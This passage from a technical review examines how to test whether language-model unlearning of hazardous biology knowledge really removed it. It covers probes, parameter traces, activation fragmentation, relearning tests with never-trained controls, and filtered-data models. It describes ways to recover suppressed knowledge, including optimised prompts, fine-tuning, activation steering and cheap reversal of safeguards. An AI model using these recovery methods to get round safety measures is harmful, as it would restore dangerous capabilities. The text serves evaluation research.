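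After unlearning, a model's multiple-choice score is no longer a reliable guide to its open-ended score. Writing an answer is normally harder than recognising it, so an ordinary model that scores at chance on multiple choice will probably write almost no correct answers. An unlearned model may score at chance because it always picks the same letter, yet still write the correct answer when asked. Because a high correlation between the two scores in ordinary models or people doesn't rule this out, investigators have to check the correlation again among unlearned checkpoints, using the same questions in both formats. They also have to compare each score with that of a never-trained model.

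## Probing a model's internal activations

Multiple-choice and written questions both depend on the model producing an answer, so a model can fail both and still have the knowledge. A probe reads the model's activations directly. To probe an unlearned model for hazardous biology, an investigator could proceed as follows:

1. Give the model each WMDP question and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token. In Zephyr-7B these are 4,096 numbers.
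2. Divide the questions into a training part and a test part, with no fact in both. An 80/20 split of the biology questions gives 1,018 and 255.
3. Train the probe to predict the correct letter, leaving the model itself unchanged. A linear probe computes softmax(A**h** + **b**), where **h** holds the activations and training sets the matrix A and the vector **b**.
4. Score the probe on the test part and compare the result with the 25 percent expected from guessing.
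5. Repeat this with the base model as the positive control and a never-trained model as the negative control.

The training score is meaningless, because a linear probe with 4,096 inputs can almost always fit 1,018 labels perfectly, even random ones. The test score is noisy, since blind guessing on 255 questions gives about 20 to 30 percent. An investigator who probes 32 layers and reports the best score would get about 31 percent by luck if the layers were independent. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so luck inflates the best score by less than that.

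### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can give a false positive by learning the answers from its own training labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the standard check. They trained probes on an early language model, ELMo, to give each word in a sentence one of 45 grammatical tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

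| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on real tags. The second can memorise almost anything, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is weak evidence of what ELMo represents. Considering selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

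*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the baseline for probes, but *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the ideal solution to such a control task is pure memorisation, which makes the task unlike real language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48 percent on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The activations themselves may make words easy to identify, in which case a high control score isn't due to the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded given the activations, which penalises probes that need a lot of effort to reach their accuracy.

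For factual knowledge, the usefulness of a control task depends on how the investigator splits the data. In this invented example, the facts come as four-option questions, each in several wordings:

| Split | True answers (%) | Random answer for each fact (%) | Selectivity | True answers, never-trained model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same facts in both parts, different wordings | 81 | 76 | 5 | 79 |
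| Different facts in each part | 44 | 25 | 19 | 36 |

In the first row, the low selectivity shows that the probe has memorised the answers. In the second, the control score is at chance whatever the probe does, because random answers can't carry over to new facts. The never-trained model also beats chance by 11 points, perhaps because the correct option is often the longest, so only 8 of the second row's 19 points of selectivity are evidence of remaining knowledge.

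A better control task would preserve such clues. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether a state copied from a chain of reasoning will lead the model to the right answer. Earlier states do so more often, so a probe could do well using only a state's position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and the real probes' AUC is still higher than the control's by an average of .284 in one model and .263 in another. With WMDP, an investigator could shuffle the correct letters among questions whose longest option has the same letter.

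### Knowledge that a probe cannot read

A probe can also miss knowledge stored in a form it can't read. Suppose the answer to a question is "yes" when two activations have the same sign and "no" when their signs differ. A linear probe would score about 50 percent, since neither activation is informative alone, while a probe with a hidden layer could learn the rule. In *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), stronger probes found residual information in small networks after training had suppressed the output. Stronger probes also memorise more easily, so no single probe avoids both errors.

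A probe that finds nothing in an unlearned model is informative only if it works on the base model. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), one probe distinguished two contrasting versions of each prompt with .93 to .99 accuracy after unlearning, compared with .99 before. That may mean only that the activations still reflect the difference in wording. Another probe was trained to predict which prompts the base model would give in to. Its AUC before any unlearning was at most .68 for one model and .58 for the other, so the paper concludes that these activations can't settle whether a precursor of the behaviour survives. Dorna and colleagues likewise saw little discernible trend when they probed their unlearned models.

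### Probes on models unlearned with WMDP

Li and colleagues attached linear probes to the layers of their RMU model and tested them on multiple-choice questions. The probes recovered little. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, reached a different conclusion with a generative probe. They retrained a separate copy of the unlearned model's decoder, the final matrix that turns activations into a score for every token, to write out answers from each layer. They rewrote the WMDP biology questions without answer options, trained the probes on 80 percent of them, and had another language model grade the answers to the rest.

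The tests used Zephyr-7B after unlearning with RMU, NPO and two other methods. RMU appeared the most thorough on multiple choice, where its model scored 31.2 percent, against 42.5 for NPO and 41.6 for SimNPO, a simpler variant of NPO. The generative probe reversed this order and recovered substantially more from the RMU model. It also recovered content from the other three models, whose own written answers had scored almost zero. The linear and generative probes differ in strength and in how they score the answer, so "probing" counts as more than one method in the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

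Without a control model that was never trained on the facts, it is hard to tell how much of the recovered content was stored knowledge. A decoder for Zephyr-7B has about 131 million weights, far more than any probe Hewitt and Liang tested. It could learn what kind of answer these questions usually have, and a grader that gives partial credit may reward plausible biology. Related questions can also appear in both the training and test sets. Running the same probe on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models would show how the probe scores when a model never learned the facts.

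### Decodable, used and obtainable

A successful probe shows that information can be decoded from a model's activations. It doesn't show that the model uses the information to produce its answers, or that a user could obtain it. Someone who claims that a capability has been removed is denying that the information is decodable, used or obtainable, apart from whatever a never-trained model would also reveal, whereas someone who claims that a hosted model is safe because it refuses is denying only that a user could obtain the information.

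Information can be decodable without affecting the output. Reisizadeh and colleagues consider a direction **v** in the space of activations to which the decoder matrix W is insensitive. If W**v** adds the same number λ to the logit of every token, then for any amount a

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W(\mathbf{h}+a\mathbf{v})+\mathbf{b}\big)=\mathrm{softmax}(W\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b})$$

because the softmax function depends only on differences between logits. A fact recorded in the value of a is then invisible in the output but easy for a probe to read. This proves that such hiding is possible, not that NPO or RMU works this way. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* gives a practical example from ordinary classifiers. Adjusting only the final layer can reduce accuracy on a forgotten class to almost nothing, while linear probes on the unchanged features recover nearly the original accuracy.

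An investigator has to intervene in a model to test whether it uses information. In activation patching, the investigator copies activations from one run into another and observes whether the output changes. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo) uses this technique to score the knowledge remaining in 150 models unlearned on TOFU.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can probe its activations, but a customer who only exchanges text with a hosted model can't.

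A claim of removal is also about the weights, but a probe reads the activations that a particular input produces. RMU disturbs an early layer, so later weights that store a fact may never receive the input needed to retrieve it. The activations could then contain no trace of the fact even though the weights still store it.

### Traces of a concept in the parameters

Some researchers therefore examine the parameters themselves. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, introduced ConceptVectors, a benchmark built on the feed-forward part of each layer, whose output **o** is a weighted sum of fixed parameter vectors:

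$$\mathbf{o}=\sum_j m_j\,\mathbf{v}_j$$

The input determines the weights m_j, while the vectors **v**_j are part of the model. Multiplying a vector by the model's output embedding matrix gives a score for every token, and for some vectors the top-scoring tokens clearly belong to one concept, such as Harry Potter.

Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B each have 352,256 such vectors. Hong and colleagues discarded 30 percent with a simple score, had GPT-4 rate how clearly the top 200 tokens of each remaining vector expressed a concept, and reviewed the best ones by hand. They then added random noise to each candidate vector and kept it only if the model's answers changed substantially for that concept but little for five others. This causal check removed 25 of 130 candidates in Llama and 65 of 245 in OLMo, leaving 285 in total.

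Existing unlearning methods hardly altered these concept vectors. In Llama, a vector's similarity to its original was .999 after gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with a retain loss. Its top 200 tokens before and after had an overlap of .988, which means about one token was replaced. Adding noise directly to a concept vector did remove knowledge and made the model harder to jailbreak. Successful jailbreaks of unlearned models also increased the activation of the concept vectors, which is evidence that the model was using the knowledge in them.

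The behavioural results separated the target concept from unrelated ones less clearly. After unlearning with gradient difference, the model's answers had a ROUGE overlap with its original answers of .372 on the target concept and .449 on unrelated ones, so both sets of answers had changed considerably.

Hong and colleagues treat a substantial change in the vector as necessary but not sufficient for removal, since other parameters may hold the same knowledge. They also deliberately chose concepts with one identifiable vector, and knowledge of hazardous biology may be spread much more widely. The test can also miss the effects of methods that edit only certain layers. Llama's concept vectors lie in layers 12 to 27, so RMU applied at layer 7 would by design leave all of them unchanged. This result would confirm that those parameters survive, but a measure of parameter change, including one based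 on Fisher information, can't show by itself whether the model can still use the knowledge they store.

### Activation fragmentation

In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) look for knowledge without training a probe. They feed the model a question and its answer, average the activations over all tokens, and subtract the average for the same text with the names replaced (for example, "Harry Potter" becomes "Alex Ryden"). The difference should represent what the model associates with the original name. Across many questions, these differences should point in similar directions if the model contains knowledge of the concept and scatter if it doesn't. The team call this scattering "activation fragmentation".

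One measure divides the questions into ten batches, finds the average direction of each, and calculates the mean squared distance between them:

$$D = 2-2\bar c$$

Here c̄ is the mean cosine similarity between batches. D is 0 when all the directions are the same and 2 when they are perpendicular on average. Other measures use entropy, which is low when the differences lie mostly along a few directions. Some measures apply the same calculations to the original activations instead of the differences.

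The team first compared 96 questions about Harry Potter with 100 about TOFU's invented authors in ten models of the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. All nine measures separated the two sets after correction for multiple tests. The largest difference was 21.5 standard deviations, but the team had chosen the layer that maximised it. In reanalyses of nine models, the difference on the same measure was between 0.5 and 1.7 standard deviations at its main settings, and the smallest was not significant.

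The comparison also confounds knowledge with subject matter. The Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, while 100 questions drawn at random from TOFU would cover about 80 different authors. The differences for TOFU might scatter simply because the questions cover so many authors. Fragmentation also does not track how much a model knows. At a common layer, Gemma-2B had the tightest cluster for Harry Potter, with a D of .22, but answered only 4 percent of the questions correctly. Qwen2.5-14B had a D of 1.12 and answered 32 percent correctly.

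The second experiment asked whether fragmentation predicts how much can be recovered after unlearning. Peleg and colleagues applied gradient ascent, DPO, NPO, NPO with an added retain term, and RMU to Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The targets were Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare. With a few incomplete results, this gave 44 or 45 runs for each of four recovery attempts:

| Recovery attempt | Strongest significant correlation | Batch measures with a stable sign | Batch measures still significant |
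|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | −.51 (distance between batches) | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Optimised text added to the prompt | −.51 (similarity of original activations) | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Steering of activations | +.48 (entropy of differences) | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Membership inference | None | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The last two columns come from a stricter check on the 26 or 27 runs that met the team's criteria for successful unlearning. A correlation's sign is stable if removing any one run doesn't reverse it. Only recovery with examples in the prompt gave stable and significant results. At least four of the eight batch measures are versions of one quantity, so the seven significant results are much weaker evidence than seven separate confirmations would be. The check also left out the measures that had correlated best with optimised text and steering.

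Greater fragmentation went with less recovery from examples in the prompt but more recovery from optimised text and steering. Peleg and colleagues suggest that examples need one coherent direction to work with, while optimised text and steering can exploit many, but they say they haven't tested this explanation. Until someone does, an evaluator can't treat high fragmentation as a sign of safety.

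The recovery attempts were also weak tests. Examples in the prompt left accuracy unchanged in 23 of 44 runs and never raised it by more than 8 points (two questions out of 25). If the correlation is with total accuracy, it may mostly reflect what the models could answer without help. The optimised text scored zero on all nine combinations of base model and concept, so it lacked a working positive control. It still scored 100 percent on many unlearned models, though each of those scores is based on five questions.

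Some of the runs may not have removed any knowledge. A run counted as successful if overlap with the reference answers was below .10 and performance on retained material held up, but the base model was already below .10 in five of the nine combinations. When RMU was applied to Llama 3, overlap for Harry Potter went from .062 to .063 and D from .594 to .595. If the model had forgotten nothing in that run, we would expect its fragmentation score to stay the same.

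## Fine-tuning as a test for remaining knowledge

A probe can miss knowledge that is still in the weights if the unlearned model no longer activates it. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can bring some of that knowledge back into use. An investigator trains the unlearned model further, repeats the original test and checks how quickly the score rises.

### Ebbinghaus's savings method

The reasoning comes from the psychology of memory. In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited for anything from twenty minutes to a month, and measured how long he needed to learn them again. He expressed the result as savings:

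$$\text{savings}=\frac{L-R}{L}$$

L is the time Ebbinghaus needed to learn a list at first, and R is the time he needed to relearn it. If L is 1,000 seconds and R is 660, the savings are 34 percent. Ebbinghaus saved about a third of the time after a day and about a fifth after a month. A list he could no longer recite had therefore left a trace, because otherwise relearning it would have taken the full time.

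Nobody knows how long a language model first took to learn a particular fact, since it met the fact in scattered documents during pretraining. Investigators therefore use a second model that never saw the material and give both models the same further training. Dorna and colleagues calculate the relearning scores in OpenUnlearning this way:

$$r=\frac{m^a_{\text{ret}}-m^b_{\text{ret}}}{m^a_{\text{unl}}-m^b_{\text{unl}}},\qquad R=\min(r,1)$$

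Here m is a model's score on a knowledge measure, with a marking the score before the extra training and b the score after it. The subscript "ret" stands for the never-trained model, which learned only the retain set, and "unl" for the unlearned one. The extra training is one pass through all 400 target questions and answers. Suppose the never-trained model goes from .10 to .40 and the unlearned model from .12 to .72. Then r is .30 ÷ .60, or .5, so the unlearned model gained twice as much from the same training. In the invented example with 40 checkpoints, the gains were 5 and 24 points, so r is .21. If the unlearned model gains less than the never-trained model, r is above 1 and the cap lowers it to 1, a perfect score.

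The ratio compares gains without accounting for starting levels. A model that rises from .50 to .80 gains as much as the control above and gets a perfect 1, although it started with far more knowledge. Dorna and colleagues limit this problem by including only models that the measure had already classed as unlearned. A damaged model can also get a good ratio because the damage slows all its learning.

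### Training on some facts and testing on others

Fine-tuning on the forget set teaches the model the facts in it, so a rising score may mean either that the knowledge was still there or that the model relearned it during the test. An investigator can subtract the effect of this relearning by using a control model that was never trained on those facts before the test, but a suitable control rarely exists for large models trained on the web.

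Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids most of this problem. They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Had it been 1949, a model that learned the date and then fully unlearned it should have ended up with the same weights, apart from random variation. Formally, the mutual information between the answer Y and the unlearned weights U(θ) is zero:

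$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it indirectly:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that nobody could work out from one another.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Train the unlearned model on four fifths of the facts, 628 questions in their experiments.
4. Test it on the other 157.

The training may undo a general tendency to hide such facts, but it shouldn't teach the answers to the test. Deeb and Roger applied this test mainly to Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient difference, and training on random wrong answers. The facts came from MMLU, a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, and a list of twentieth-century events and their years. For all of these, they report a recovery rate of at least 88 percent when unlearning had reduced accuracy on retained material by no more than 5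 percent.

The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the test facts after the extra training, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training. Both are raw accuracies on four-option questions, so a model that knows nothing still gets credit for guessing. How much knowledge 88 percent represents depends on the original model's score:

| Original model (%) | Unlearned model at 88 percent recovery (%) | Share of above-chance accuracy recovered (%) | Recovery rate of a model that only guesses (%) |
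|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35.2 | 68 | 63 |
| 60 | 52.8 | 79 | 42 |
| 80 | 70.4 | 83 | 31 |

The correction lowers the figure, but the conclusion still holds, at least where the original model did well. Sampling error is modest; Deeb and Roger estimate it at no more than about 5.5 points either way for each accuracy.

A more serious weakness is that Deeb and Roger had no control model that had never been trained on the facts learned in pretraining. On WMDP, 628 practice questions could teach a model to exploit shortcuts. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gets 46 percent of the biology questions right. The list of years offers fewer such clues, and accuracy recovered there too, even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on material the model was meant to keep fell to 25 percent. A badly damaged model can therefore still hold the facts it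 was supposed to lose.

There was, however, a control for a fourth set of facts, random birth years for invented people, which the model first had to be taught. A model that had never learned these birth years scored at most 31.2 percent after the extra training, close to what guessing would give as the best of several runs. On this set, the recovery rate was below 35 percent for two of the three unlearning methods and high only for RMU. If the original model knew nearly all the birth years, 35 percent is only about 10 points above guessing. Tests that use freshly taught facts, as TOFU does, may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

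An earlier draft reported recovery for these two methods as well. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger found that a few invented people appeared more than once with different birthdays, and removing the duplicates reversed the result.

Deeb and Roger also built a positive control with deliberately hidden knowledge. They taught a model the birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first half. Accuracy on the hidden facts fell to 35 percent, and the extra training brought it back to 83 percent. The test can therefore detect at least one kind of suppression. They warn that it could miss knowledge if a method hid each fact in a separate part of the model. It also can't test for a skill such as programming, which an investigator can't divide into independent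 facts.

These results date from October 2024, and later work mostly supported the conclusion that the unlearning methods of the time left knowledge in place. A month later, Doshi and Stickland (2024) reported in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* that training on unrelated data almost completely restored earlier performance. In more recent tests with maths problems, Fan and colleagues found the same for NPO but very little recovery for RMU. By then, other researchers had begun to question the relearning tests themselves.

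### What the extra training adds

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that such tests can both overstate and understate how well unlearning worked. They discuss an earlier study by Łucki and colleagues, in which Zephyr-7B scored 64.4 percent on WMDP biology before unlearning and 29.9 percent after RMU. Training on five examples from the retain set raised the score to 62.4 percent, recovering 94 percent of the loss.

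Re-teaching probably doesn't explain most of that gain. The model gave about 410 more correct answers, and five examples can't contain 410 facts. The examples might teach a shortcut, such as always choosing the longest option, but that would still leave the model 16 points short of 62.4. Feng and colleagues also treat the result as a sign of weak unlearning.

Feng and colleagues' evidence for re-teaching comes from Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU's 200 fictional authors were invented. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten about each author, and trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, although it had never seen the material and so had nothing to recover. They attribute the rise to spurious correlations in the questions, but some of it may have been real learning. If they drew the 500 questions at random, about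 94 percent of the authors would appear in at least one, and a question about an author's birthplace may help with another about the same author's themes. Either way, an investigator without this control would have mistaken the rise for returning knowledge.

The format of the training data also matters. Feng and colleagues trained two unlearned models, one unlearned with NPO on multiple-choice questions and the other with RMU on research papers, on retain material in both formats. The models generally needed fewer examples to recover when the format matched the one used for unlearning. An investigator who doesn't know how a developer did the unlearning may therefore pick the wrong format and underestimate the remaining knowledge. Measured recovery also depended on the scoring method. After further training, accuracy returned to the base model's level when Feng and colleagues compared the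 probabilities of the answer letters, but not when they compared the probabilities of the full answers, particularly for NPO.

### How much a prompt can carry

Feng and colleagues raise the same objection to tests that add optimised text to the prompt, which leave the weights alone. In the study by Łucki and colleagues, 100 tokens of such text raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP biology to nearly 55 percent. Feng and colleagues compare two quantities. Specifying one of four options takes two bits, so getting 55 percent of about 1,300 answers right takes

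$$1300\times\log_2 4\times0.55=1430\text{ bits}$$

The model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so 100 tokens can carry up to

$$100\times\log_2 32000\approx1500\text{ bits}$$

The text could therefore, in principle, contain the answers.

The first figure is too high because it counts lucky guesses as information. If errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, a source that is right 55 percent of the time supplies about 0.29 bits per question, or about 380 bits in all. The prompt has more than enough room for that. But Łucki and colleagues optimised it on fewer than ten examples, and a search that never uses the other answers has no obvious way to write them into the prompt. It could more easily find text that changes how the model handles multiple-choice questions in general.

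To support their suspicion, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the WMDP biology test itself, then used seven examples to optimise text on that copy. Adding the text to the ordinary model's prompts raised its accuracy from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. The text may have carried over answers from the copy or helped the ordinary model use knowledge it already had. Repeating the procedure with a copy that had never been trained on the test answers would distinguish between these explanations.

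### Two principles for relearning tests

Feng and colleagues propose two principles. *Minimal information injection* means a test should add as little information to the model as possible, and they suggest investigators state an "injection budget". *Downstream task awareness* means a test should cover the ways people will use the model, including written answers.

The first principle, applied strictly, would rule out the relearning test in OpenUnlearning, which gives the model every target answer. That test still works because the never-trained model receives the same answers and the ratio removes their effect. Deeb and Roger used 628 training questions, far more than five, but took care to keep the test facts out of them. The amount of information matters less than whether the investigator can account for it. Keeping the amount small is the best protection when there is no control, but it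 makes the test more likely to miss knowledge that takes longer to bring back.

The second principle holds up better. Feng and colleagues searched for short prompts that would make a model give the correct WMDP answer. When the model only had to choose a letter, RMU and NPO both lowered the success rate slightly. When it had to write the answer, RMU lowered the rate and NPO raised it above the base model's. If a developer had reported only one task, their conclusion about NPO would have depended on which one they chose. For a hosted chatbot, the natural choice is the format that customers use. With open weights, users can choose whichever format works best, so the highest score counts, unless a never-trained model also reaches it.

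### Similar sentences and similar topics

If unrelated text can revive unlearned knowledge, investigators need to know which text does so best. The 2025 paper on the BLUR benchmark (not the unlearning method of the same name) concluded that recovery depends on how close the new text is in topic to the unlearned material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) identified two flaws in that comparison. The more relevant training sets were often larger, so models trained on them received more updates. Recovery also rises and falls during training, so a single measurement can miss the peak. When Yoon and colleagues trained on each set for the same number of steps and compared the best scores, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. For Harry Potter trivia, "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as passages about Harry Potter.

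They then separated topic from sentence structure. They made Llama 2 7B unlearn ten TOFU authors and tested whether further training would restore the authors' full names. One training set asked other questions about the same ten authors. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the test. They measured the similarity of two sentences as

$$\mathrm{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

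where d is the number of single-character edits that turn one sentence into the other and |s| is a sentence's length. The average similarity to the test questions was .23 for the first set and .45 for the second.

| Further training steps | Names recovered, same authors (%) | Names recovered, same sentence pattern (%) | Never-trained model, either set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 23 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
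| 35 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| 47 | 0 | 70 | 0 |

The never-trained model in the last column recovered nothing, so the re-teaching objection doesn't apply to this experiment, and the names must have come from the unlearned model's weights. The result for Phi-1.5 was different, probably because a model has to write out an invented name in full, whereas it can pick a multiple-choice option by its style. There seem to be only about ten target names, so the difference between 80 and 70 percent is one name.

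Yoon and colleagues attribute the effect to the opening phrase, which is nearly the same in all the answers. Unlearning lowered the probability of that phrase more than the probability of the name. When they supplied the phrase, the unlearned model completed it with the correct name about 90 percent of the time. Rewording the forget-set questions in many ways beforehand made unlearning suppress the names themselves. After enough of this unlearning, training on similar sentences no longer brought the names back.

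"Syntax" may be too narrow a word for the cause, because the second training set shares both its sentence pattern and its task, naming an author, with the test. In another experiment, training on questions and answers about other fictional worlds revived knowledge of Harry Potter, while training on a text that contained or partly contained five of the ten answers had little effect. Some scores in that experiment ended up higher than before unlearning. Another language model graded how well each reply answered the question, so part of the gain may come from practice at answering questions. Either way, an investigator who trains only on text about the target subject and sees no recovery may have chosen the wrong kind of text.

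Models that had learned to refuse, or to say "I don't know", recovered almost completely within a few steps, faster than models treated with gradient ascent or NPO. Fast recovery after fine-tuning on similar but harmless text is therefore one way to recognise a refusal.

### Models that never learned the material

Models trained on filtered data show how a model behaves when there is little or nothing to relearn. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on WMDP's biology forget set for up to 10,000 steps (305 million tokens). They report that the models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after pretraining, and note that researchers had usually undone such safeguards within several hundred steps.

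The main comparison was with circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, but left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged. Such articles contain little of the tested knowledge, so the circuit-broken model must have kept it, and the filtered models had little to recover. The savings method predicts this pattern.

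Tests of the filtered models can also give false positives. Optimised changes to the models' activations raised their multiple-choice scores, but not their scores when O'Brien and colleagues rated each full answer separately. The researchers suspect that the changes activated general tricks for multiple-choice questions. They also trained models on biology papers that a language model had rewritten to be false. They expected this to make the models more ignorant, but it often raised the filtered models' test scores. False statements can't teach correct facts, so the gains probably came from familiarity with the subject's vocabulary and from better guessing.

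Filtered models can still use a passage that contains the answer, but models with circuit breaking mostly can't. When O'Brien and colleagues asked 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, the models with circuit breaking did badly even with the abstract in the prompt, so their low scores without it are weak evidence that the knowledge is missing. Models with both safeguards resisted either further training or supplied information, but no model resisted both at once.

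### Biological models with excluded data

A similar test can be run outside language, on biological models trained without viral data. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. They then trained each filtered model on the excluded proteins until it matched the unfiltered model of the same size.

All model sizes recovered. The two smallest had recovered by the first measurement, while the largest needed 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations), which cost 47 to 79 dollars. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this was less than half a percent of the model's pretraining compute. The filtered model had never learned these proteins, so it had no forgotten knowledge to recover. It could learn them with little compute because of what it had already learned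 about other proteins. Quick recovery is therefore a sign of hidden knowledge only if a model never trained on the removed material recovers more slowly.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, used a design closer to Deeb and Roger's. They trained the genome model Evo 2 on some of the viral species missing from its original data and tested it on others. Within 50 steps, or 0.72 hours on one processor, it predicted the sequences of an unseen species about as well as it predicted harmless sequences from its original training data. However, related species share much of their genetic sequence, so the training had partly taught the model what it was tested on. Testing on viruses from a different genus, a broader biological group, comes closer to Deeb and Roger's requirement of independent facts. In those tests the improvement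 was much smaller, and in one case it was not significant after 2,000 steps.

Filtering the training data also doesn't guarantee that the ability is missing to begin with. *ViroBench*, a May 2026 benchmark, reports that a DNA model trained without any viral sequences was still highly competitive at classifying viruses. The paper suggests that the model learned from viral fragments embedded in the genomes of other organisms.

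### Naming a training budget

With enough training, any capable model can learn the target subject, so "the knowledge does not come back" is only meaningful for a stated amount of training. These invented scores extend the earlier example:

| Further training steps | Never-trained model (%) | Unlearned model (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 27 | 1 |
| 100 | 31 | 51 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 66 | 18 |
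| 10,000 | 70 | 71 | 1 |

An investigator who tested only before training or only after 10,000 steps would find almost no difference between the models. The knowledge that remained in the unlearned model shows up only in between. The never-trained model needs more than 1,000 steps to reach the score that the unlearned model reaches after 100, so the savings are over 90 percent. A removal claim should therefore cover every budget b up to a stated maximum B:

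$$M_u(b)-M_n(b)\le\Delta_U\quad\text{for all } b\le B$$

The symbols are the same as in the equivalence test, but both scores are now measured after training with budget b. The claim should report the number of examples and tokens as well as the number of steps, because a step can process a few sentences or a few million tokens. It should also report the compute used, whether the examples contained the tested facts, the format of the examples, and how many training settings the investigator tried. The control needs an equally thorough search for good settings, or the comparison will favour whichever model was tuned more carefully.

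A small difference from the control supports the claim that a capability was removed, but not that the model is safe. The filtered protein models had never learned the excluded material, yet restoring their performance cost less than 80 dollars. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in O'Brien and colleagues' language model would cost less than 100 dollars for someone who already has suitable data and knows how to train a model. A developer who cites removal as a reason to release weights should therefore report both the largest budget at which the model still learned no faster than the control and the smallest at which it regained the capability.

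## Whether the loss is confined to the target knowledge

A model so badly damaged that it can't write a sentence will fail every test of hazardous biology, and it may also be very hard to retrain. A model that has lost all its knowledge of biology will fail those tests too. In neither case is the loss specific to bioweapons. To claim that a model has lost the target knowledge and kept the rest, an investigator needs discriminant evidence, which should cover adjacent knowledge, meaning other knowledge from the same field as the target.

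An almost unchanged MMLU score is weak evidence that adjacent knowledge is intact. Of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, 410 cover virology, college biology or computer security. If a model's accuracy on these fell from 70 percent to chance, its overall score would drop by only about 1.3 points.

### The general ability factor

Ordinary models that do well in one subject usually do well in others, which makes tests of different subjects hard to tell apart. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), a single general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance in benchmark scores, compared with 40 to 50 percent for general intelligence in people. The paper notes that its benchmarks may have been too similar, which would inflate the figure. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75 percent for 156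 models and ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports average correlations between benchmarks of .56 and .73 in two earlier studies. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports an exception, a correlation of only .04 between a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge, though from a small set of models.

Suppose that a test of hazardous biology (H) and a test of ordinary biology (O) have nothing in common except the general factor g. With all variables standardised,

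$$H=\lambda_H\,g+s_H,\qquad O=\lambda_O\,g+s_O,\qquad r_{HO}=\lambda_H\lambda_O$$

where the λs are loadings and the terms s are specific to each test. If g accounts for 75 percent of the variance in both tests, each loading is about .87 and the tests correlate at .75. Two different measures of hazardous biology would have to agree more closely than that before their agreement said anything about hazardous biology in particular.

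These studies used general benchmarks, not tests of hazardous knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) reports both kinds of score for four ordinary models. The models scored 62.3, 64.5, 69.8 and 81.5 percent on WMDP biology and, listed in the same order, 54.5, 60.4, 65.7 and 80.7 percent on general MMLU subjects. Four models are too few for a reliable correlation, but their identical ranking on both tests is what a general factor would produce.

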